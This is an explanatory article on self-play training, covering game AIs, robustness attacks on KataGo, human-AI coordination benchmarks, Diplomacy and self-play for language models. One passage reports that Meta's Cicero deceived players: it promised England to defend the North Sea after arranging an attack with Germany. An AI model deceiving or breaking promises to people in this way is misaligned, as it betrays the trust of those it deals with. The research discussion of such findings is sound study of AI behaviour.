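# Self-play training and its uses in multi-agent, cooperative and alignment research

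## How does self-play training work, and why can it go in circles?

Self-play trains an agent, usually a game-playing program, by having it play with current or past copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. The opponent improves as the learner does, so a program that starts with random moves faces an equally weak opponent at first and stronger ones as it gets better. Nobody has to supply a teacher or a library of expert games.

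Self-play is almost as old as artificial intelligence. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used it in 1959, but the field later mostly dropped it until a backgammon program brought it back. Pollack and Blair (1998) recall in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that researchers dropped it partly because self-taught players tended to develop eccentric, brittle strategies that did badly against experts.

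### Three systems

Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network took in a backgammon position and put out an estimate of how the game would end. To move, the program scored every position it could legally reach and picked the best one for the side whose turn it was, with the same network playing both sides. The difficulty is that the true result arrives only at the end, after fifty or more moves, and does not reveal which of them mattered. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, handled this by training each estimate towards the one that followed it:

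$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at move $t$, $w$ is its weights, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the network put White's chances at 0.5 and then, one move later, at 0.6, the term in brackets is 0.1, and the weights shift so that the earlier position scores a little higher next time. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction of that shift, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches positions further back. On the last move the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, and over many games it affects the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back towards the opening.

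TD-Gammon's weights started out random, and its first games ran to hundreds or thousands of moves. Even so, after 200,000 games, a network given only the checker positions reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had been trained on expert games. With Neurogammon's hand-made features added, TD-Gammon played better than every earlier backgammon program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players in 1991. Version 2.1, after 1.5 million training games, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

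Pollack and Blair doubted that the learning rule explained this success. They replaced it with a much simpler method: add random noise to the champion's weights, let the mutant play the champion, and move the champion slightly towards any mutant that won. After 100,000 rounds, their player won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences. They argued that backgammon suits self-play unusually well because the dice push games into positions that neither copy would have chosen, and one roll can reverse who is winning. They warned that in a deterministic game such as chess, a self-taught player may keep replaying the same narrow set of games and stay weak outside them.

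Go has no dice. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, injected randomness into its own move choices and put a search inside the training loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules and the symmetries of the board but no human games. For any position the network produces a list $p$ of probabilities, one per move, and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that forecasts the result for the side to move. A tree search then runs 1,600 short lookaheads, steering towards moves that $p$ favours or that earlier lookaheads found good. The share of lookaheads that went through each move forms a second list of probabilities, $\pi$, which usually picks stronger moves than $p$ does. The program plays both sides from $\pi$ until the game ends and records the winner as $z$, either +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights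 $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network gave a side $v=0.6$ and that side lost, the term is $(-1-0.6)^2=2.56$; a forecast of −0.9 would have given 0.01. The second term is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$, so the network learns to predict immediately what the search needed 1,600 lookaheads to find. The third, with $c$ set at 0.0001, discourages large weights and so guards against memorising the training games. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. A new network replaced the current best in generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

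After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout training, without the oscillation that earlier researchers had warned about.

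OpenAI Five used self-play to learn Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side sees only in part, with some 20,000 decisions per game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network of about 159 million parameters over ten months, with a copy of it controlling each hero. OpenAI (2019) put the total experience at about 45,000 years of play. The latest policy played itself in 80% of the games and an older version in the other 20%. The older opponents were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor can forget how to play against others. Each old version had a score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, and versions with high scores were drawn more often, so the agent kept facing opponents that could still beat it.

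In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a game restricted to 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI then opened it to the public to see whether people could exploit it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure is somewhat inflated because it counts the 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

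Go, backgammon and Dota 2 between two teams are zero-sum games, meaning that one side's gain always equals the other's loss. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest. Every two-player zero-sum game has a value $V$: the first player's equilibrium policy earns at least $V$ on average against any opponent, and the second player's earns at least $-V$. If the players alternate seats, these two amounts cancel, so a player who follows the equilibrium policy in both seats does not lose on average to any opponent.

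This guarantee is defensive, so it does not ensure big wins over weak players. It also fails in cooperative games, where a policy can be in equilibrium with its own copy and still do badly with an unfamiliar partner. It is the right goal for training in two-player zero-sum games, but the basic self-play loop instead trains a policy to beat its latest copy.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how an agent can keep beating its previous version without improving. Suppose the first copy always plays rock and each later copy plays the best response to the one before it. The second copy plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each new copy wins every game against its predecessor, so a chart of those wins looks perfect however long training runs. But if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the copies never get any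 closer to it.

In fictitious play, a learning rule from the 1950s, each new copy is instead a best response to the average of all past copies. The table gives each move's total score against all the copies so far. When two moves tie, the new copy plays the one its predecessor did not.

| Past copies (rock, paper, scissors) | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Next copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | paper |
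| 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | paper |
| 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | rock |

From there, the copies repeat a cycle of three rocks, three papers and three scissors. The counts never differ by more than a few, so each move's share approaches one third. After 294 copies, there are 97 rocks, 98 papers and 99 scissors.

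The individual copies still go in circles, and the right opponent can beat any one of them every game. Only the average converges, so the average is the one to deploy. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Neural fictitious self-play (2016) keeps a second network that learns to imitate the agent's own past play, and the theoretical guarantee depends entirely on that network. Robinson's result does not extend to all games. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three moves per player, and payoffs that do not sum to zero, in which fictitious play cycles forever.

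Papers sometimes blur the distinction between an agent's latest copy and the average of its past copies. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on fictitious play for continuous control, states that self-play can in principle reach equilibrium if each round of learning yields a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, however, even perfect best responses do not lead to equilibrium if they respond only to the latest copy.

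### Transitive and cyclic games

Why, then, did AlphaGo Zero improve so steadily? Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, gave the standard answer. Write $\phi(v,w)$ for how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$. A game is transitive if each agent has a rating $f$ and results depend only on the difference:

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

In such a game, a learner that beats its latest copy has a higher rating, so it also beats every earlier copy. Self-play relies on this. The Elo system of chess ratings is similar, but it turns the rating difference into a probability of winning. Under that system, self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent, because the learner has almost nothing left to learn from a fixed opponent once it wins nearly every game, while a copy of itself is always a close match.

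Cyclic games are the other extreme. In these games, every agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set of opponents. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, each agent is a point $(v_1,v_2)$ in a disc, and agent $v$ scores $\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1$ against agent $w$. A small training step against a copy of itself moves an agent at right angles to its line to the centre. The new agent always beats the old one, but the path only winds round the disc. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most real games have both, and cycles are especially common where players move simultaneously or hide information, as in poker and StarCraft.

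AlphaGo Zero's 55% test compared each new network with just the current best one, so it was a sound test of progress only to the extent that Go is transitive.

The remedies all widen the set of opponents. The one that takes the least computation is to play some games against past versions, as OpenAI Five did. Population training keeps a varied set of agents instead. In one family of methods, policy-space response oracles, the trainer plays every agent in the population against every other and computes an equilibrium mixture from the results. It then trains a new agent against that mixture and adds it to the population. Balduzzi and colleagues tested two versions on Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing limited forces among several battlefields, and on a continuous variant of it. Both did far better than plain self-play. In the better version, each agent concentrated on opponents it could already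 beat, which kept the population diverse.

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind published in 2019, did this on a large scale in a group of agents called a league. Its main agents trained against themselves and against frozen copies of all the agents in the league, playing more often against those that beat them. The league also included exploiters, which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole and did not have to be good at StarCraft in general. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank, above 99.8% of ranked human players.

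More recent work tries to make the latest policy itself converge, which avoids storing or averaging old ones. In *GARIP* (2026), plain gradient self-play on rock-paper-scissors keeps spiralling outward, while a method that pulls the policy towards a running average of its past converges to the equilibrium. On Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, the method's policy had an exploitability (the amount by which a best response beats it) of 0.076, against 0.30 and 0.54 for two rival methods at their default settings. Fictitious play, an older method, scored 0.043 with exact best responses. Exact best responses are only available in tiny games, so this version isn't practical for larger ones, but its score suggests how much accuracy the approximations lose.

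### The attacks on KataGo

Go is too large for anyone to compute an exact best response, so researchers instead train one and test how well it does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo is the strongest openly available Go program and learns through a training loop similar to AlphaGo Zero's. They froze KataGo and trained a second network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the goal was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and played weak early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones with more search.

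The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. After Wang and colleagues fixed that weakness, they trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same strategy also worked on other top Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

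The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. This is a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in a game that many had thought close to transitive at high levels of skill. Some theorists had argued that cycles fade as players improve. That may be true among players who are trying to play well, but an attacker doesn't have to try to play well.

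Self-play probably missed the weakness because a copy shares it. Training would correct the mistake if one copy attacked the ring, but both copies judge the ring to be safe, so those games hardly ever happen. This explanation suggests that showing KataGo enough rings would fix the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, already introduced by KataGo's developer, was to start a small fraction of training games from ring positions. For the second, the team ran nine rounds of training, alternating between an attacker and a defender. For the third, they rebuilt the program on a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use. Each defence coped well or fairly well with the original attack, and the team then trained new attackers.

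| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions the defender examined per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Tempts KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker of the race | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Fresh attacker, another ring | 81% | 512 |
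| Nine-round arms race | The same fresh attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original attack | 78% | 65,536 |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move, so most of these are defeats of a superhuman player. Retraining made attacks less reliable, and they took more computing power. The new attacker in the arms race almost never won once the defender searched more deeply. But that attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, and nearly all the new attacks still used rings, in shapes no harder for a human to handle than the first.

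The vision transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining one, though they do not exclude deep learning in general. The arms race suggests to me that training against too narrow a range of opponents is only part of the problem. The defender played 18% of its games in each round against a ring-building attacker, yet what it learned about one ring did not carry over to the next.

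Too narrow a range of opponents causes only part of the failure, and the rest comes from poor generalisation from one ring to another.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways forward. One is to find attacks using less computing power, since attacking used 18 times as much as defending in their arms race. The other is to replace plain self-play with population methods or with the equilibrium-seeking training that DeepMind used for the board game Stratego; they tested neither on Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) takes the first approach with a method called MADRID, which searches directly for game situations in which a fixed agent blunders, without training an opponent.

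## Why do self-play agents cooperate badly with people, and what helps?

In a cooperative game, an agent trained by self-play can fail when paired with an ordinary partner who is trying to help, whereas exposing KataGo's weaknesses took an attacker trained for that purpose.

In a two-player zero-sum game, it does not matter which equilibrium a player learns, because all optimal policies are interchangeable, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out. An opponent's mistakes do not hurt the player either. Neither holds when the players share a reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the effect of mistakes with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent makes the move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative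 game, it makes the move that should earn both players 8, but they get only 1 when the human makes a mistake.

Even perfect players can fail together if they have learned different conventions. Driving on either side of the road works, for example, but only if everyone drives on the same side. Self-play settles on one convention largely by chance, depending on its random starting weights. After that, neither copy of the agent gains by switching alone, so training doesn't push them to explore other conventions.

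### The lever game

$S(p,q)$ is the average reward that policies $p$ and $q$ earn together. Self-play training raises $S(p,p)$, the self-play score. The cross-play score is $S(p,q)$ where $q$ comes from a separate training run. Researchers use cross-play as an easy-to-run test of zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate well with a partner never met in training, without practising together first.

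*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how much self-play and cross-play scores can differ. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play learns to pull one of the nine, so $S(p,p)=1$. A second training run also learns to pull one of the nine, but has only a 1/9 chance of settling on the same one, so the cross-play score averages about 0.11. Agents could get 0.9 every time by pulling the tenth lever, the only one they can tell apart from the others, but ordinary self-play never learns to do this because 0.9 is less than 1.

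Other-Play changes what training maximises:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[S(p,\phi(p))\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, such as a shuffle of the nine equal levers. If $p$ pulls one of the nine, its relabelled copy pulls each of them equally often, and the average score is again 0.11. No shuffle moves the tenth lever, so pulling it scores 0.9 and is the best choice. In effect, the agent practises with partners that have made every arbitrary choice differently.

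The designer has to specify for the algorithm which relabellings are harmless. Labels can also help players coordinate, so experimenters have to control them. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models play repeated lever games in which every lever gives the same reward. The models need numbers to refer to the levers, so each player sees its own shuffled numbering. Without the shuffling, both players could coordinate by choosing lever 1.

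Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give costly hints about colour or rank. Shuffling the colours changes nothing in the rules, so training shuffled them separately for each player. Twelve agents per method gave these averages:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
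| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one bad pairing of plain self-play agents, the first player used a colour hint to mean that its partner should discard a card, but the partner thought it meant to play a different one. Other-Play removes codes that depend on particular colours, but not all codes. For example, one agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled.

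Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had seemed like a flexible partner because it averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. A good cross-play score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with people, though a poor one is still a bad sign.

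### Overcooked

Most research on cooperating with people has used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Carroll and colleagues built five kitchens that pose different difficulties. In one, a ring-shaped corridor, the cooks block each other unless they go around in the same direction.

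They trained some agents by self-play and others in a small population of three. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players' moves. They then trained another agent by reinforcement learning with this imitation as its partner. A second imitation, trained on games held back from the first, stood in for a human in tests. The self-play agents did very well with themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the first imitation came closer to the best achievable score with the stand-in.

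Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over self-play was significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games from this analysis, many because people tested or obstructed the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

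In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept trying to go round in one direction, walking into people until they gave way.

Collecting human games is expensive, so *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains without them. It first trains 32 agents by self-play, each from different random weights, so that they arrive at different conventions. It saves a copy of each agent at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end, to represent beginners, average players and experts. A new agent then learns a best response to all 96 copies. The copies no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

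In a trial with 114 people, human-agent teams delivered more soups when the agent was trained by Fictitious Co-Play than when it was trained by self-play, together with a population of agents, or with a human model (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all three, though its advantage over the agent trained with a human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). A population trained together provides less variety because its members learn to play alike.

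The agent cooperated much better when its training partners included beginners and half-trained agents. Paired with a stand-in for a human, it averaged 10.6 deliveries after training with them and 4.7 after training without them, though still with 32 experts from separate runs. If clashing conventions were the main cause of poor cooperation, training with those experts should have largely fixed it, so the result suggests that much of the problem had other causes.

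In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) try to separate two causes of poor cooperation. An unfamiliar partner may follow a different convention, or it may just move slightly differently and create situations the agent never encountered in training. In the second case, a self-play agent can freeze because its partner left a plate on an unusual counter, even though dealing with the plate requires no coordination.

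To remove the second cause, they trained ten agents, paired them all with one another, and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then went back to training with a copy of itself, but started its games from these saved situations. They repeated this ten times. No agent trained with another, so the agents could not agree on a convention. The table gives average points per game.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play, added situations | Cross-play, added situations | Gap |
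| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Two of the kitchens had no problem to begin with. In the other three, the gaps between self-play and cross-play scores add up to 283 points, and training on the added situations cut them by 57%, to 123. That understates the benefit, because self-play scores rose too. The new cross-play scores close 84% of the gap to the original self-play scores. So unfamiliar situations account for between just over half and most of the gap. Clashing conventions can account for at most the rest, some of which may also come from situations the agents still had not seen. The largest remaining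 gap is in the ring-shaped kitchen, where going clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well.

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original kitchens are a poor test of coordination, and built harder ones. In the new kitchens, each cook sees only nearby squares, the recipe changes, and often only one cook can see the current recipe. Self-play agents invent codes to communicate it, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one small kitchen, they scored 154 with themselves but −55 in cross-play, with agents they hadn't trained with, because serving the wrong dish loses points. Adding unfamiliar situations to training raised the cross-play score only to −17, Other-Play raised it to 4, and Fictitious Co-Play raised it to 46. No method came close to the self-play score, so in these kitchens the agents' conventions are the obstacle to coordination.

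### Varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work if a single agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. Their agent trained only with a copy of itself, but in a new kitchen each game, and never trained in the five standard kitchens.

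Eighty people played in two of the standard kitchens, the ring and Counter Circuit. The new agent scored higher with them than Fictitious Co-Play did, even though Fictitious Co-Play had trained in those kitchens. E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's moves partly random and trains the agent to predict them, had also trained there and scored higher than the new agent. People still rated the new agent as the better partner, and it bumped into them least. In 100 newly generated kitchens, E3T and Fictitious Co-Play scored zero.

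Jha and colleagues tried varying both partners and kitchens by combining E3T's partly random partner with the generated kitchens, but the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They blamed the extra noise, and thought that larger networks and longer training might help.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combined diverse partners with diverse environments. They trained a set of partners by self-play across generated kitchens and saved each at three skill levels, as in Fictitious Co-Play. A new agent then trained with these frozen partners, also across generated kitchens, while learning to predict the kitchen's state one step later. The agent must anticipate its partner's move to predict this accurately.

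In a trial with 73 people in the same two standard kitchens, this agent scored higher than five other agents, including Jha and colleagues' agent and Fictitious Co-Play. People also found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. The trial did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in the earlier trial. Varied partners alone do not explain the result, because cross-play scores dropped clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task.

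The two teams disagree about whether varied environments are enough. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on a simple foraging game in which both players must stop at the same one of two goals. Agents that had practised with many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with new partners, so conventions had formed despite the variety. When both the positions and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Jha and colleagues had found almost no such problem in a similar game where the players must reach different squares. Their agents scored 0.931 with strangers, against 0.955 for perfect play. Since the games are so similar, the opposite results probably depend on details of the task. Varied kitchens clearly help agents handle unfamiliar situations, but it is much less certain that they also prevent clashing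 conventions. Neither team tested its agents in Gessler and colleagues' hidden-recipe kitchens, where such clashes do the most damage.

### Diplomacy

Unlike Overcooked, where players share the same goal, Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Everyone writes down orders in secret and reveals them together. All units are equally strong, so a successful attack usually needs support from another unit, often another player's. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game is designed to prevent anyone from winning without help, so players have to form alliances, which they can later break. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves.

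In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. A player may have more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders in a turn, so a network proposes a short list for each player, and the program adds promising variations. The program then computes an approximate equilibrium among these options, plays it, and trains the networks on the result. DORA became superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum version of the game.

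In seven-player Diplomacy, how well an agent did depended on the other players. An agent trained on human games did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, and a single DORA underperformed when it played with six human-like agents. The game evidently has more than one equilibrium, and self-play had found one that people do not use. More computing power would not have fixed this, because nothing in the rules singles out the human equilibrium.

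Starting self-play from a policy that imitates people helps somewhat, but the policy then drifts away from human habits. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planner called piKL that holds it in place with a penalty. The agent maximises

$$\tilde u(\pi)=u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau)$$

where $u$ is the ordinary expected reward, $\pi$ gives the agent's probability of choosing each set of orders, and $\tau$ gives the probabilities that a model of human play assigns to them. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ strays from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of straying. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed and option $a$ earns $Q(a)$ on average, the best policy chooses it with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

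Suppose people choose option A 90% of the time and option B 10%, and B's reward is 0.1 higher. With $\lambda=1$, the agent chooses B about 11% of the time, much as people do. With $\lambda=0.1$ it chooses B 23% of the time, and with $\lambda=0.01$ almost always. If A and B have the same reward, it keeps to the human 90:10 split whatever $\lambda$ is. So a small penalty lets the agent improve on human play when one option is better, but the agent still follows human habit when choosing between equally good conventions, whereas plain self-play settles on one by chance.

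In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) put this penalty inside the self-play loop. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that other players have a range of $\lambda$ values, since some people play more conventionally than others. It uses a low $\lambda$ for its own moves, so it can respond strongly to the human-like play it expects from others. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

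### Cicero

Full Diplomacy adds private conversation, which makes the problem of conventions severe. Bakhtin and colleagues remark that an agent trained from scratch by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Meta's Cicero, published in *Science* in November 2022, therefore uses a language model trained on messages from human games. Cicero's planner, developed from piKL, predicts what every player will do from the board and the conversation so far, and chooses orders for Cicero. The language model receives these orders, along with the orders Cicero is trying to get from the player it is addressing, and writes a message to fit the plan. Filters then discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

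Meta entered its Cicero agent anonymously in 40 games in an online league. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Meta's researchers wrote that they had trained Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. They taught the system how messages relate to plans using turns on which people's messages matched their later moves, and they based each of Cicero's messages on orders it was planning. In *AI Deception* (2023), Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed the claim of honesty after reading transcripts of the games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised England that it would defend that sea, and told Germany once England believed it.

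Cicero made its promise to England after it had arranged the attack with Germany, so, as Park and colleagues point out, a later change of plan does not explain this broken promise. Changes of plan may explain many of its other broken agreements, which is one defence of Cicero. It recomputes its plan throughout the turn, so a message can be true when Cicero sends it and false by the time the orders come in, and its training never required it to keep a promise after a better move appeared.

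## Can language models improve by training against themselves?

Cicero's language model learned to write from human games. More recently, researchers have trained language models through self-play, hoping they would improve without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero's reward came from the rules of Go, which determine who has won. No such rule determines whether a piece of text is good, so much depends on where a language model's reward comes from.

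### Text games scored by a program

One approach is to keep training on games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, all presented as text. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and then a move. A program carries out the move and, when the game ends, gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or each player 0 for a draw.

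Training uses a policy gradient. If a player did better than expected, the update makes everything that player wrote more likely, and if the player did worse, less likely. Over $N$ records of play, each from one seat, the step is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-b_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is what the player wrote during the game, and $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, writes it. $R_i$ is the player's result, and the baseline $b_i$ is the average result for a player in that seat. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, who averages −0.4, a win counts as 1.4.

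When the same model plays both seats, its average result is zero in every game, however well or badly it plays, so training cannot improve that average, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAMESMITH*. Each seat therefore has its own objective, the model's average result against a copy that the update treats as fixed, and the update adds the two gradients. Separate baselines also matter. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%.

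With the baselines in place, self-play on the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4, while imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised it only to 39.7. Models that had already received more training gained less from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4.

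Liu and colleagues also trained the model against fixed opponents. Its performance collapsed against random moves. It improved against Mistral and Gemini models, then levelled off once it had learned to exploit them. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. A model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its earlier self, so that steady rate is weak evidence of the continued learning Liu and colleagues take it to show. Better evidence is that self-play raised benchmark scores more than training against the fixed opponents did.

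Three games is a small set, so Li and colleagues had a language model write more. It fills in the rules inside fixed templates that control the scoring, and a second model also programs each game from the same description. They discard the game if the two versions ever give different results. This produced 26 new games. The model being trained on them first imitates games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, then plays against itself. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks.

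| Model | Before training | After imitation | After its own self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the smallest model, 17.0 of the 19.4 points came from imitation and 2.4 from self-play. Little of the 17.0 came from the games themselves, since imitating the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems gave a score of 60.8. The gain from self-play also depended on how baselines were set. With SPIRAL's method, it shrank to 0.2 points, and two of the other models scored slightly lower than they had after imitation alone.

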